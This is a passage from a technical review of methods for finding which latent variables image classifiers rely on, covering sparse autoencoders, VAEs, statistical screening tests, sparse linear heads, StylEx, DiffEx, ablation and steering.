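An SAE variable is off for most images, so its average depends on both how often and how strongly it is active. Researchers therefore often look only at the inputs that activate a variable most and count the classes among them. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) does this for a classifier that distinguishes 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The classifier represents each image as a 7 × 7 grid, and the SAE describes each of the 49 patches with 8,192 variables.

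For each variable, Sharma took the 50 patches in the test set that activated it most and computed the share p_c that came from each class c. The largest share is the top-class fraction. The class entropy, −Σ p_c log p_c, is zero if all 50 patches come from one class and grows as they spread over more classes. Sharma reports both for eight variables, chosen by hand because they were interpretable and covered different parts of an aircraft. For three of them, all 50 patches came from a single aircraft family (the Boeing 737, the Boeing 747 or the Dash 8). The top-class fraction was 0.98 for a variable for the struts between a biplane's wings and 0.36 for one for flap track fairings, the pods under a wing that house the flap mechanism.

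These figures describe the class only when the variable is at its strongest, so they don't measure how many images of the class activate it. A variable for the landing gear of a Boeing 737 could have a perfect score and still be inactive for every 737 photographed with its wheels up. A variable with a low score can still be useful, as flap track fairings narrow down the possibilities even though many airliners have them.

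The 49 patches from one family of biplanes probably come from far fewer than 49 photographs, because the test set has only about 1,000 images, or 14 per family on average. Common classes also supply more patches, so each class's share of the patches is best compared with its share of the dataset.

In an earlier step, Sharma shortlisted 100 variables by their average activation over their top 50 patches. This ranking depends on the scale of each SAE variable, which is arbitrary unless training controls the length of the decoder columns, so the shortlist can leave out variables merely because their numbers are small. High selectivity also doesn't guarantee influence. Setting any one of the eight variables to zero didn't change any predicted class, even on the images where that variable was most active.

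### False positives among thousands of variables

A test at the 5% level wrongly flags about 5% of the variables that have no association with the class. If none of 8,192 variables were related to the class, it would flag about 410 of them. Testing each variable against each of 70 classes would take 573,440 tests and, if there were still no real associations, produce about 28,700 false positives. Many of these would look convincing, because people are good at finding a theme in any set of pictures.

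The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 8,192 variables a p-value must be below about 0.000006 to pass. This limits the probability of even one false positive to 5%, but weak associations rarely pass. A more lenient approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the variables kept. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the m p-values from smallest to largest, finding the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and keeping the first k variables. Its standard guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a certain way, and tests on latent variables from the same network may not meet this condition.

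Neither correction removes variables like the background in Waterbirds. The background is associated with the label in those images, so keeping it is not a statistical error.

### Testing conditional independence

Conditional relevance can be tested with error control too. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, developed such tests for image classifiers. Their variables are concept scores: the network's representation of an image projected onto a direction that stands for a word such as "stripes". They test these scores against the model's output Ŷ, not the true label, using two null hypotheses:

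- marginal: Ŷ is independent of V_j;
- conditional: Ŷ is independent of V_j once all the other concept scores are known.

For example, a model's score for "dog" may be higher when "stick" is present, because dogs in photographs often carry sticks. Yet the score may not depend on "stick" once "tail" and "paws" are known.

The weights of a linear head are not enough to determine whether its score and a concept are marginally dependent. If the head's weight vector is at right angles to the concept's direction, changing the representation along that direction leaves the score unchanged, but Teneggi and Sulam prove that the score and the concept can still be dependent. The entries of the representation are correlated across images, so its values along two directions at right angles can rise and fall together.

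Their tests take the form of a bet against the null hypothesis. The bettor starts with a wealth of K_0 = 1, and after each round

K_t = K_(t−1) × (1 + s_t κ_t),

where s_t is the fraction staked and κ_t, between −1 and 1, is the payoff. In the marginal test, each round takes two new images and swaps their concept scores. The payoff is positive if the real pairs of concept score and model output fit the pattern seen in earlier images better than the swapped pairs do. If the two quantities are independent, real and swapped pairs are statistically the same and the average payoff is zero. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. With α = 0.05, the test rejects independence as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

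The conditional test keeps the image's other concept scores and, instead of swapping V_j, draws a new value for it from the values that typically occur with those scores. If the model's output consistently fits the real value better than the redrawn ones, V_j contributes something that the other concepts don't.

Stronger dependence usually leads to earlier rejection, so the number of rounds also ranks the concepts. To test m concepts together, Teneggi and Sulam raise the threshold to m/α for the first concept accepted, m/(2α) for the second, m/(3α) for the third and so on. With 20 concepts and α = 0.05, the first three thresholds are 400, 200 and about 133. The first matches the Bonferroni correction, and the full procedure controls the false discovery rate however the concepts depend on one another.

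The tests were checked on artificial images of coloured digits in which the dependencies had been set by design. The number of blue zeros influenced the number of green fives, which in turn influenced the number of red threes. Blue zeros were therefore marginally relevant to red threes but conditionally irrelevant given the green fives. A network that counted the digits with over 99% accuracy had learned the same structure, and the conditional test kept its false positives for blue zeros within the limit. With only 100 images, however, this test ranked an unrelated digit above green fives. A version that could detect only linear patterns almost never rejected independence, even where a dependence existed.

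The results on photographs are harder to interpret. For each of ten animal species, Teneggi and Sulam tested 20 attributes, ten that the species has and ten that it lacks, on eight vision-language models. They compared the ten highest-ranked attributes with the ten that the species has, using F1, which combines the share of picks that were right with the share of right answers that were picked. The marginal test scored 0.65, the conditional test 0.57, and a sparse linear classifier trained on the concept scores 0.53. Picking ten attributes at random would score 0.5 on average, so none of the methods did much better than chance. That doesn't show that the tests failed, because an attribute the animal lacks can still be important to the model. For example, a model may lower its score for "zebra" when it detects wings, but this comparison would count wings as a mistake.

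The guarantee for the conditional test assumes that the redraws come from the correct distribution, which has to be estimated from data. Teneggi and Sulam consider this feasible because they test only about 20 concepts. With thousands of SAE variables, the others may almost determine the one being tested. The redrawn values would then hardly differ from the real ones, so the test would rarely detect anything.

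The test's result also depends on which variables are on the list. Suppose a classifier uses only the bird, and the background matches the bird in 95% of images. The background is conditionally irrelevant to the output if the list includes a variable for the bird, but becomes conditionally relevant if the VAE or SAE failed to learn one. In that case, the test correctly detects a dependence on the background even though the classifier doesn't use it.

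### The weights of a sparse linear classifier

Fitting one linear classifier to all the variables judges them together and selects among them in the same step. The elastic net does this by adding two penalties to the usual error. For a numerical target y_i it minimises

(1/2n) Σ_i (y_i − β_0 − Σ_j β_j v_ij)² + λ [α Σ_j |β_j| + ((1 − α)/2) Σ_j β_j²].

For class labels, a logistic loss replaces the squared error. λ sets the overall strength of the penalties, and α, between 0 and 1, divides that strength between the two penalties. This α is unrelated to the significance level of a test.

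The first penalty, called L1, is what removes variables. If the variables are standardised and uncorrelated, and r_j is the average of v_ij y_i, the solution is

β_j = sign(r_j) × max(|r_j| − λα, 0) / (1 + λ(1 − α)).

With α = 1 and λ = 0.1, a variable with r_j = 0.3 gets a weight of 0.2, and one with r_j = 0.05 gets exactly zero. The squared penalty, called L2, shrinks weights but never sets them to zero.

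L1 and L2 penalties treat correlated variables differently. Suppose two variables are identical and the best prediction needs their weights to sum to 1. Weights of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) have the same L1 penalty, so L1 alone may give one variable all the weight and make the other appear irrelevant. The L2 penalty uses the sum of squared weights, which is 1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, so it splits the weight equally. But with ten identical variables, each would get a tenth of the weight, and a cut-off based on weight size might then discard all ten.

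Unequal scales also distort the selection. A variable recorded in numbers ten times smaller needs a weight ten times larger to have the same effect, and so incurs a larger penalty. The usual remedy is to standardise every variable to mean 0 and variance 1, but this magnifies the active values of SAE variables that are rarely active. A variable that equals 1 on one image in 10,000 and 0 on the rest has a standard deviation of 0.01. After standardising, its active value is about 100, so a small weight on it can decide how that image is classified.

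A linear classifier works well in the leaf example, giving colour a positive weight and light a negative one. It can't use two variables if the class depends only on whether they match, because no weighted sum of the two can represent a match.

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, used the elastic net to replace a trained network's prediction head with a sparse one, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The candidate variables were the entries of the representation that the network passes to the head. The solver handled all of ImageNet in about six hours on a single graphics card. A ResNet-50 classified 74.0% of ImageNet images correctly with its original dense head and 72.2% with the sparse head. They report that using 20 to 30 of the 2,048 variables for each class keeps accuracy close to the original.

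They then limited each head to either the ten variables with the largest weights for each class or all the others. Places-10 is a set of photographs of ten kinds of scene, so random guessing gives 10% accuracy. The "robust" network had been trained to resist small malicious changes to its input.

| Network and head | All variables | Ten largest weights | The others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
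| ImageNet, sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| ImageNet robust, dense | 61.2% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| ImageNet robust, sparse | 60.0% | 45.8% | 19.8% |
| Places-10, dense | 83.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Places-10, sparse | 77.4% | 77.4% | 10.0% |

The largest weights of the original ImageNet head summarize it poorly, since keeping only ten variables per class lowers accuracy by more than 15 percentage points. Refitting the head with a sparsity penalty concentrates the decision in a few variables. Wong and colleagues conclude that the top variables of the sparse heads are necessary and largely sufficient, which is true of those heads but may not be true of the original. With the dense head of the Places-10 network, ten variables per class do as well as all 2,048, but the other 2,038 do nearly as well. The information is therefore highly redundant, and the sparse head depends on a few variables because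 of the penalty.

With 20 variables per class, the sparse head as a whole may still need almost all of the 2,048 variables. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the head has around 20,000 weights, an average of ten for each variable. The fit also uses the true labels, so the selected variables may not be the ones that mattered most to the original head.

The sparse head is easier for people to follow. Wong and colleagues showed annotators pictures of five variables that a head used for an unnamed class, along with their weights, and asked which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. Annotators chose correctly 63.0% of the time for the sparse head and 35.6% for the dense one, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With the sparse head, they chose correctly 57.3% of the time even when the right photograph belonged to a different class, so they were doing more than recognising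 the object. The experiment used the robust network, whose variables are easier to visualise, and a sparse head with about 39 variables per class.

Weights can also rank variables without removing any. In *Learning disentangled representations for explainable chest X-ray classification using Dirichlet VAEs*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2023) trained a VAE with 1,024 latent variables on 52,943 chest X-rays, together with four logistic classifiers, one each for lung opacity, fluid around the lungs, medical devices and no finding. They replaced the usual Gaussian prior with a Dirichlet distribution, which makes the variables positive and sum to 1. They chose its settings so that a few variables would be large and most would be close to zero.

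The Dirichlet prior had only a small effect on accuracy. On 10,000 test images, the area under the curve (AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking) was between 0.75 and 0.87 for the four classes, compared with 0.74 to 0.87 for an ordinary VAE. The difference was clearer when Harkness and colleagues redrew each X-ray while changing the variable with the largest gradient, the one to which the classifier's output was most sensitive. With the Dirichlet prior, the changes often appeared where a radiologist would look, and sometimes in irrelevant but revealing places, such as printed annotations or the position of the shoulders. With the ordinary VAE, they were spread over the whole image. But the classifiers used all 1,024 variables, and the study doesn't report how accurate they would be with only the top variable or the top 20. It therefore supports using single variables to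 illustrate decisions more than it supports replacing the full set with a few.

### Choosing how many to keep

All of these screens produce an ordering or a list that depends on a threshold, so someone still has to decide how many variables to keep. The usual method is to plot accuracy against the number kept. In the digit experiment by Mendonça and colleagues, the curve is almost flat for the last five of the 16 variables, which suggests keeping 11. Dropping the other five removed only about 4% of the model's parameters.

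The elastic net curve comes from fitting the classifier repeatedly while lowering λ. When λ is high enough, every weight is zero. The first variable to enter is the one most correlated with the target, so the path begins as a marginal screen. Later variables enter according to what the earlier ones leave unexplained. Wong and colleagues set aside 10% of the training images and chose the sparsest head whose accuracy on those images was within 5% of the best. They describe this threshold as illustrative, and the right tolerance depends on the use. On the Places-10 test set, the chosen head was 5.9 percentage points less accurate than the dense one.

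The images used to choose the cut-off must not be used for screening. With a few hundred images and thousands of variables, some variables will match the labels by chance across the whole collection, including the held-out images. If the screening includes those images, even pure noise can appear to predict the class. Choosing the best of many cut-offs on the same held-out images also makes its measured accuracy slightly too high, so the final accuracy should be measured on a third set.

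Methods should be compared at the same number of variables, not the same penalty. Hu and Sejdinovic report that their class-separating VAE kept an AUC of 0.970 for telling men from women in photographs of faces under a strong L1 penalty, while an ordinary VAE fell from 0.948 to 0.744. But the first classifier retained 9.4% of its variables and the second 2.7%, counting those with weights at least a tenth of the largest, so part of the gap may come from having more variables. Across their five runs on X-rays of COVID-19 patients, the retained share averaged 10.0% with a standard deviation of 12.9 percentage points, so a single penalty strength led to sets of very different sizes.

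A different approach is to estimate in advance how many dimensions the task needs. Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality*, compress the input and the quantity to be predicted into k numbers each and estimate the mutual information between the compressed versions. They increase k until the estimate stops rising and take that k as the task-relevant dimension.

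The result depends on the critic, the network that scores whether two compressed versions belong together. A common critic multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the products. It needed five dimensions on artificial data with four true dimensions, and many more than one on data with one true dimension in several clusters. Gulati and colleagues instead pass both lists through a small additional network, which gave the correct number in both cases. To avoid repeating the training for every k, they train once with a large k and compute (Σσ_i)² / Σσ_i², where the σ_i are the singular values of the covariance between the two lists. For example, four equal values and sixty zeros give 4. About 1,000 samples were enough in their main examples, but the method fails if each dimension carries too little information.

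They tested it on artificial data and physics problems such as videos of pendulums, not on image classifiers. For classification, the answer would also be less useful than it sounds, because the compression can be any function of the image. With two classes, it can be the probability of the first class, which contains all the information the image gives about the label. A two-class task therefore needs only one dimension, even if a person would have to name a dozen visual properties to explain how to compute it.

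## Screening variables by changing them and watching the classifier

A screen based on association can't distinguish a variable that the classifier uses from one that merely accompanies it. A more direct test is to change the variable and see whether the output changes. Given an encoder E and a decoder G, compute the latent variables v = E(x) of an image x, change only v_j to get v′, decode both versions and run the classifier on each. The effect on the score for class k is

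Δ_jk(x) = f_k(G(v′)) − f_k(G(v)).

The comparison uses the decoded image G(v) rather than the original x because encoding and decoding can themselves shift the score, for instance by blurring the picture. The variables are ranked by their average Δ over many images. To keep the ranking fair, each variable is moved by the same number of its own standard deviations, since larger changes tend to have larger effects.

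Screening variables by changing them takes far more computation than measuring association. Testing 5,000 variables in both directions on 1,000 images requires decoding and classifying 10 million altered images.

### Three variables, two of them used

Let z_1 and z_2 be independent variables that equal +1 or −1 with equal probability. The model outputs their product, z_1 × z_2. A third variable, z_3, matches the output in 90% of images, but the model does not use it.

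| Variable | Information about the output | Outputs that flip when the variable flips |
|---|---|---|
| z_1 | 0 bits | 100% |
| z_2 | 0 bits | 100% |
| z_3 | 0.53 bits | 0% |

If z_1 is +1, the output equals z_2 and is still equally likely to be +1 or −1, so z_1 alone provides no information about the output. z_3 provides 0.53 bits, which is 1 bit minus the 0.47 bits of uncertainty that remain when a guess is right 90% of the time. A screen that ranks variables one at a time by mutual information would therefore keep z_3 and discard z_1 and z_2, the two variables the model uses. Flipping each variable and watching the output correctly identifies those two.

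However, averaging the results can hide the effect of z_1. The average causal effect compares the mean output when z_1 is set to +1 in every image with the mean output when it is set to −1. Both means are zero because z_2 is positive half the time. Detecting the effect of z_1 requires comparing each image with its own altered copy and averaging the absolute change in output.

### Training a generator to separate what matters to the classifier

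The variables of an ordinary VAE may not include anything that the classifier uses. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, bring the classifier into the training. They divide the latent variables into K factors α, which are meant to move the classifier's output, and L factors β, which describe everything else about the image. The classifier stays fixed. Training adjusts the VAE to maximise

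I(α; Y) + λ D.

Y is the classifier's output, not the true label. D measures how well the VAE fits the images, using the same objective as an ordinary VAE, and λ sets the weight of D. Without D, the decoder could make α influential by producing images unlike any in the dataset.

Mutual information usually measures association, so its use here needs a justification. The causal quantity that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues want is information flow, which has the same form as mutual information but uses the distribution of Y after someone sets α to a value, written p(y | do(α)). The two are equal in their model for the following reason:

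- If someone sets α, β keeps its usual distribution. p(y | do(α)) is therefore the classifier's output averaged over β drawn from p(β).
- If someone only observes α, the average is over β drawn from p(β | α).
- The factors are independent by assumption, so p(β | α) = p(β) and the two averages are the same.

Replacing p(y | do(α)) with p(y | α) in the formula for information flow gives the mutual information I(α; Y). Independence is needed because the two measures can differ when the variables are dependent. For example, z_3 depends statistically on z_1 and z_2, and it has 0.53 bits of mutual information with the output but an information flow of zero.

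O'Shaughnessy and colleagues estimate I(α; Y) during training by drawing about 100 values of α and 25 values of β for each. They decode every combination and record the classifier's probabilities. Averaging over β gives p(y | α), and averaging again over α gives p(y). The estimate is the uncertainty in p(y) minus the average uncertainty in p(y | α). The method needs the classifier's probabilities and their gradients with respect to the image, but no labels for the visual properties.

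The objective scores the α factors jointly, which matters in the three-variable example. For two factors,

I(α; Y) = ½ [I(α_1; Y) + I(α_2; Y)] + ½ [I(α_2; Y | α_1) + I(α_1; Y | α_2)].

With α_1 = z_1 and α_2 = z_2, the first bracket is zero and the second is 2 bits, for a total of 1 bit. Adding up the information from each factor separately would give zero.

The procedure for choosing the number of α factors starts with none:

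1. Train with β factors only, adding more until the fit to the images stops improving. This fixes the total number of factors.
2. Convert one β factor into an α factor, and raise λ until the fit is about as good as in step 1.
3. Repeat step 2 until I(α; Y) stops rising, and use the settings from just before it levelled off.

When the data follow a standard bell curve in every direction, one can work out what the method finds. For a linear classifier, the best single α factor points along the classifier's weight vector. For a classifier that requires two conditions at once, a small λ makes both α factors point in the same direction, halfway between the two conditions, because that direction changes the output most. A larger λ increases the angle between them.

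The image experiments used pictures of 28 × 28 pixels. For a network that tells handwritten 3s from 8s with 99.6% accuracy, the procedure chose one α factor and seven β factors. Changing the α factor opened or closed the loops that distinguish a 3 from an 8. Changing the β factors affected traits such as slant and thickness but not the classification. For a network that sorts T-shirts, dresses and coats, the procedure chose two α factors and four β factors. Replacing an α factor with a random value significantly lowered the classifier's accuracy, while replacing a β factor had a negligible effect.

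O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also show how a high I(α; Y) limits the error in predicting the classifier's output from α. With three classes, I(α; Y) can't exceed log 3, or about 1.10 nats. Their clothing experiment reached 1.03 nats, so knowing α leaves at most 0.07 nats, or 0.10 bits, of uncertainty about the output. If the best guess is wrong a fraction π of the time, for π up to one half, at least 2π bits of uncertainty remain. The best guess from α is therefore wrong at most 5% of the time. This bound applies to images the decoder generates and may not hold for real photographs that the VAE reproduces badly.

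### What the independence assumption does to the pictures

Requiring independent factors simplifies the mathematics but can make the explanation misleading. In the three-variable example, the product z_1z_2 is independent of z_1. A generator could therefore use one α factor for the product and one β factor for z_1, and still produce the same images equally often. The α factor alone would then carry the full 1 bit, and the procedure would stop at K = 1. Raising α while holding β fixed would raise z_2 in images where z_1 is +1 and lower it in images where z_1 is −1. A viewer would see one property change in opposite directions for no visible reason. This is another case of the identifiability problem, and using the classifier's output in training doesn't remove it.

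The unused variable, z_3, causes a different problem because it can change along with α. To reproduce the dataset, the generator has to draw z_3 so that it matches the product in 90% of images. It can do this with an independent factor that records whether the two match, but then changing α with that factor held fixed also changes z_3. The same could happen with a classifier trained on Waterbirds that used only the bird. An α factor that turned landbirds into waterbirds might also replace the land with water, and viewers could wrongly conclude that the classifier uses the background.

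### StylEx and its search procedure

Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining in Style*, applied the idea to larger, more realistic images with a system called StylEx. It trains a StyleGAN together with an encoder, so that it can reconstruct and then alter a real photograph. The classifier enters the training in two ways. The generator receives the classifier's output for the original image as an extra input, and the training loss includes

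L_cls = KL(C(x′) ‖ C(x)),

where C(x) is the classifier's output for the original and C(x′) its output for the reconstruction. This penalises a generator that draws a convincing image but leaves out a detail the classifier needs. The remaining losses reward realistic images and accurate reconstruction.

A procedure called AttFind then searches the thousands of style coordinates for those that raise the score of a chosen class y:

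1. Collect images that the classifier does not assign to y.
2. Move each coordinate up and then down in every image, and average the change in the score for y in each direction.
3. Discard any coordinate for which both directions raise the average score.
4. Keep the coordinate and direction with the largest average.
5. Remove the images in which that change raised the score by more than a set threshold, and return to step 2 until the list is long enough or no images remain.

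Step 5 makes AttFind resemble forward selection, because it selects each new coordinate for its effect on images that the earlier ones did not account for. Step 3 keeps only coordinates with a consistent direction, so that an explanation can be something like "adding glasses makes the face look older to the classifier".

The same step discards z_1. Let y be the class whose score is the output z_1z_2, so that AttFind starts with images where the output is −1. In half of them z_1 = +1 and z_2 = −1, and in the other half the signs are reversed. Setting z_1 to +1 leaves the first half unchanged and raises the output of the second half from −1 to +1, so the average rises by 1. Setting z_1 to −1 raises the output of the first half instead, and the average again rises by 1. AttFind rejects z_1 because both directions raise the average, and it rejects z_2 for the same reason. Changing z_3 has no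 effect, so the search selects no variables, although the classifier depends entirely on z_1 and z_2.

This problem can also arise with real photographs. A classifier might label a leaf as normal only if its colour suits the lighting. Making the leaf yellower would then raise the score in some photographs and lower it in others.

### How often ten changes flip the decision

Lang and colleagues measured how often changing up to ten of the selected coordinates flipped the classifier's decision, using 1,000 random images per classifier. For comparison, they used a method by Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman that screens by association, picking the coordinates whose values differ most between the labels relative to their spread. They also ran AttFind on a standard StyleGAN trained without the classifier.

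| Classifier | Association, standard GAN | AttFind, standard GAN | AttFind, StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Age, as perceived | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Gender, as perceived | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |

The first two columns compare the two kinds of screening on the same type of generator. Changing the variables does better on every classifier except the retinal one. The comparison somewhat favours AttFind, because it selects coordinates by their effect on the classifier, which is also what the test measures. Still, gaps as large as 14.3% versus 82.7% suggest that the coordinates most associated with a label can have little influence on the classifier's output.

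Training the generator with the classifier hardly matters for faces but is essential for retinas. The standard GAN drew only healthy retinas, so changing a coordinate could not add signs of disease. The supplement to *Explaining in Style* reports that StylEx's top retinal attributes were recognisable signs such as exudates (fatty deposits) and haemorrhages. For leaves, the top attributes included spots and a rotten tip.

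Changing ten attributes flipped only a quarter of the classifier's decisions between cats and dogs, which Lang and colleagues attribute to the large visual differences between the two animals. With 40 attributes, the share rose to 94%. The number of attributes needed can therefore vary widely between classifiers.

The 100% for retinas also calls for caution, because the generator learns from the classifier's responses and could learn faint patterns that move the score without corresponding to anything a person would recognise. The user study provides some evidence against this for the leading attributes of the classifiers for faces, leaves, and cats and dogs, but it did not cover retinas. Participants saw two animations of one attribute changing, then picked which of two further animations showed the same attribute. They were right between 91.6% and 98.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing.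 With the association-based coordinates, accuracy ranged from 65% to 91%.

A second group described attributes in one to four words. For all but one of the StylEx attributes, all the descriptions shared a word, such as "glasses". In the supplement's examples, people agreed less on how the attribute changed, with some writing that the glasses got bigger and others that they got smaller or narrower.

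A 2022 replication, *[Re] Explaining in Style*, rebuilt the training code because the original was unavailable. It used three datasets at lower resolution and a user study with 54 people. The results support the claims that people can identify the attributes "to a certain degree", that the attributes are distinct and that they can flip decisions. The replication's images were much poorer than those in the original study, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. It also found that the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, rose with the number of attributes changed, so decisions that flip only after many changes depend on the least realistic images.

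### Flipping a decision is weaker than reproducing the outputs

Lang and colleagues call the flip rate a test of "sufficiency", but sufficiency as defined earlier requires producing the classifier's output from the retained variables alone. Changing a few variables can reverse almost any decision even if those variables explain little about why the classifier made it.

Suppose a classifier adds up 100 independent variables, each following a standard bell curve, and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. The total has a standard deviation of 10. Moving ten of the variables by two standard deviations each shifts the total by 20, enough to flip about 95% of decisions. But those ten account for only a tenth of the variation in the total. A reduced model that added only those ten would match the classifier's decision on about 60% of images, compared with 50% for guessing.

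The flip test can also miss variables that the classifier uses. If a classifier outputs "waterbird" whenever it detects either webbed feet or water, removing one cue from an image that has both doesn't change the output. A screen that changes one variable at a time would therefore find no effect for either cue on such images, even though together they determine the output.

The bound by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues is more relevant to a reduced model because it concerns predicting the output from α while the other factors vary. A flip rate involves no such prediction. It shows that the selected variables can affect the decision, which is useful for finding a bias but doesn't justify discarding the other variables.

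### Diffusion models

Training a new GAN for each classifier is slow, and someone still has to inspect and name the selected coordinates. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) presents DiffEx, a method that avoids both steps by using a ready-made text-to-image diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise. A vision-language model is given sample images and proposes a hierarchy of attributes, such as "beard" with "goatee" below it. An editing tool then adds each attribute to the photographs, and the classifier scores the results.

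DiffEx uses the hierarchy to keep the search manageable. It scores the broad groups first, keeps the best few above a threshold, and then tries their subtypes, keeping a subtype only if it scores higher than its group. In a classifier of cats and dogs, adding a collar raised the score for "dog". In a classifier of perceived age, changing lip colour or eye make-up alone had little effect, but changing both shifted the output significantly towards a younger age.

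Kazimi and colleagues define an attribute's influence as the average absolute change in the score. This measure would detect z_1, whose effects have opposite signs in different images. But their search ranks attributes by the average score after the edit. When outputs are equally divided between +1 and −1, setting z_1 to either value would leave that average at zero, so the search could miss it.

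Unlike StylEx, DiffEx tests only named properties, so it can't discover one that the vision-language model didn't list. It also depends on how well the editing tool changes one property without changing others. Fifty people rated this, and the average was about 3.2 out of 5 for both birds and faces. Kazimi and colleagues acknowledge that entangled edits may confound the classifier's scores. For instance, if adding grey hair also adds wrinkles, an age classifier that uses only wrinkles will appear to use hair colour.

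In another study, 35 people chose which of four attributes best explained an edited picture of a bird. They were right 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx and 53% with a heat map. But the DiffEx participants also saw the vision-language model's name for the attribute, so part of the advantage may come from being shown the answer.

### Unrealistic images and changes that come in groups

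Every method that decodes an altered image faces a trade-off between keeping the image realistic and changing one property at a time. The classifier's response to an image unlike anything in the dataset may be a poor guide to how it handles real photographs. But when the image stays close to the dataset, properties that usually occur together tend to change together, and the response can't be attributed to any one of them.

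In Waterbirds, changing a landbird into a waterbird while keeping the forest background produces an unusual image, but the training set contains 240 images with mismatched birds and backgrounds, so the result is at least plausible. If every yellow leaf in a dataset were also wrinkled, there would be no real image of a smooth yellow leaf to compare with an edited one. The classifier would still score the edited image, but whether that score was informative about its decisions on real leaves would depend on how the network extrapolates.

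A VAE can separate influential factors from uninfluential ones and still draw unrealistic pictures. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues repeated the clothing experiment with a smaller VAE that had 8 filters per layer instead of 64. The α factor they display still changed the classification and the β factor didn't, but the pictures no longer looked much like the training images.

Before changing any variables, one can compare the classifier's accuracy on original and reconstructed images, as O'Shaughnessy and colleagues do. People, or separate classifiers trained for the purpose, can then identify which properties changed in each edited image. If hair colour and wrinkles both changed, the edit tests the two together and can't separate their effects.

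### Ablating the variables of a sparse autoencoder

With an SAE there is no need to draw an image, because the change takes place inside the classifier. The procedure encodes the activations z into SAE variables, sets v_j to zero or to some other value, decodes the result back into activations and runs the rest of the network. If the only remaining step is a linear head, the effect of setting v_j to zero follows directly from the weights. The score for class k changes by

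−v_j (w_k · d_j),

where d_j is the variable's direction in the decoder. Earlier in the network, the later layers can amplify or cancel the change, so the experiment has to be run.

The SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, and this alone can change the classifier's output. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, replaced CLIP's image representations with SAE reconstructions and found lower accuracy in most cases. On Tiny-ImageNet, one version's accuracy fell from 56.6% to 30.6%. A researcher who removed a variable and compared the result with the original network would wrongly attribute this loss to the removed variable. The right comparison is with a reconstruction that keeps every variable.

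Sharma used that comparison in the aircraft experiment, where setting any one of eight variables to zero changed no predictions. Removing a variable from all 49 patches lowered the score of the correct class by 0.098 on average. Removing it only from the patch where it was strongest lowered the score by 0.007, which is unsurprising because the network averages over the patches before classifying. Removing a random variable had almost no effect, but this is a weak control because most SAE variables are inactive in any given image.

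Changing the image had a much larger effect than changing the variables. When Sharma blurred a block of up to 3 × 3 patches around the point where a variable was most active, 22.0% of predictions changed and the score fell by 4.5. Blurring a random block changed 4.5% of predictions. For the variable that responds to flap track fairings, blurring changed 54% of predictions, while removing the variable lowered the score by only 0.012.

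One explanation, which Sharma favours, is that the classifier's evidence is spread over many variables. Another is that the blur doesn't isolate the variable, because a full block covers nearly a fifth of the picture and blurring it affects everything the network represents there. Random blocks may also contain more sky than aircraft. The blur therefore shows only that the variable is active in an important part of the image, not that the variable itself is important.

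A variable may be active in one part of an image because of something in another part, since a vision transformer moves information between patches. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) tests this in CLIP by inserting image patches in order of importance and measuring how quickly a variable's activation returns. Patches chosen by tracing the activation back to the input restored it much better than the patches where the variable was most active. Researchers who name or test a variable using its most active patches can therefore end up looking at the wrong part of the image.

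### Steering

Steering sets a variable to a high value, whereas ablation sets it to zero. Steering measures how much the variable could affect the classifier's output if it were strongly active, while ablation measures how much it contributes to the output for a particular image. For example, steering a variable for dragons may change the output greatly even if that variable contributes nothing for any photograph in the dataset.

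Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, set SAE variables in CLIP to 150, above which they saw no further change, and recorded how the probabilities of 5,000 words shifted. They scored each variable on how concentrated this shift was. The score is close to 1 if the variable moves all the probability to one word, and about 1/n if it spreads the probability evenly over n words. Of 12,000 variables in a late layer, 1,322 scored above 0.10, and about 100 moved almost all the probability to one word.

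The remaining variables had weak or diffuse effects. Joseph and colleagues suggest that some may not affect the output, some may affect it only in combination with others, and some may represent things the vocabulary has no word for. If a variable works only in combination, setting it alone to 150 may produce activations unlike any that occur naturally. Unrealistic images raise the same problem, but it is harder to notice here because there is no picture to inspect.

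They also report that steering SAE variables reached about 550 words, compared with 50 for steering the network's own neurons. But each test used a quarter of the available units, which was about 12,000 variables and only 192 neurons. The SAE's advantage comes from having more variables, since each neuron tested reached more words on average than each variable did.

Better accuracy after steering doesn't necessarily show that individual variables matter either. Chatzoudis and colleagues raised CLIP's accuracy by up to 4.12 percentage points by amplifying all of an image's active SAE variables by the same factor. They show that, apart from the reconstruction error, this moves the representation from z to

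z + a(z − b),

where a is a constant and b is close to the average representation. The operation exaggerates how an image differs from the average, which one could do without an SAE. A selective version, which used the true labels of similar images to decide what to amplify, improved accuracy by up to 21.44 points, to 85.4%. But steering with the same labels and no SAE reached 84.1%, so most of that gain came from the labels. Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that the variables most important for reconstruction need not be the most useful for prediction.

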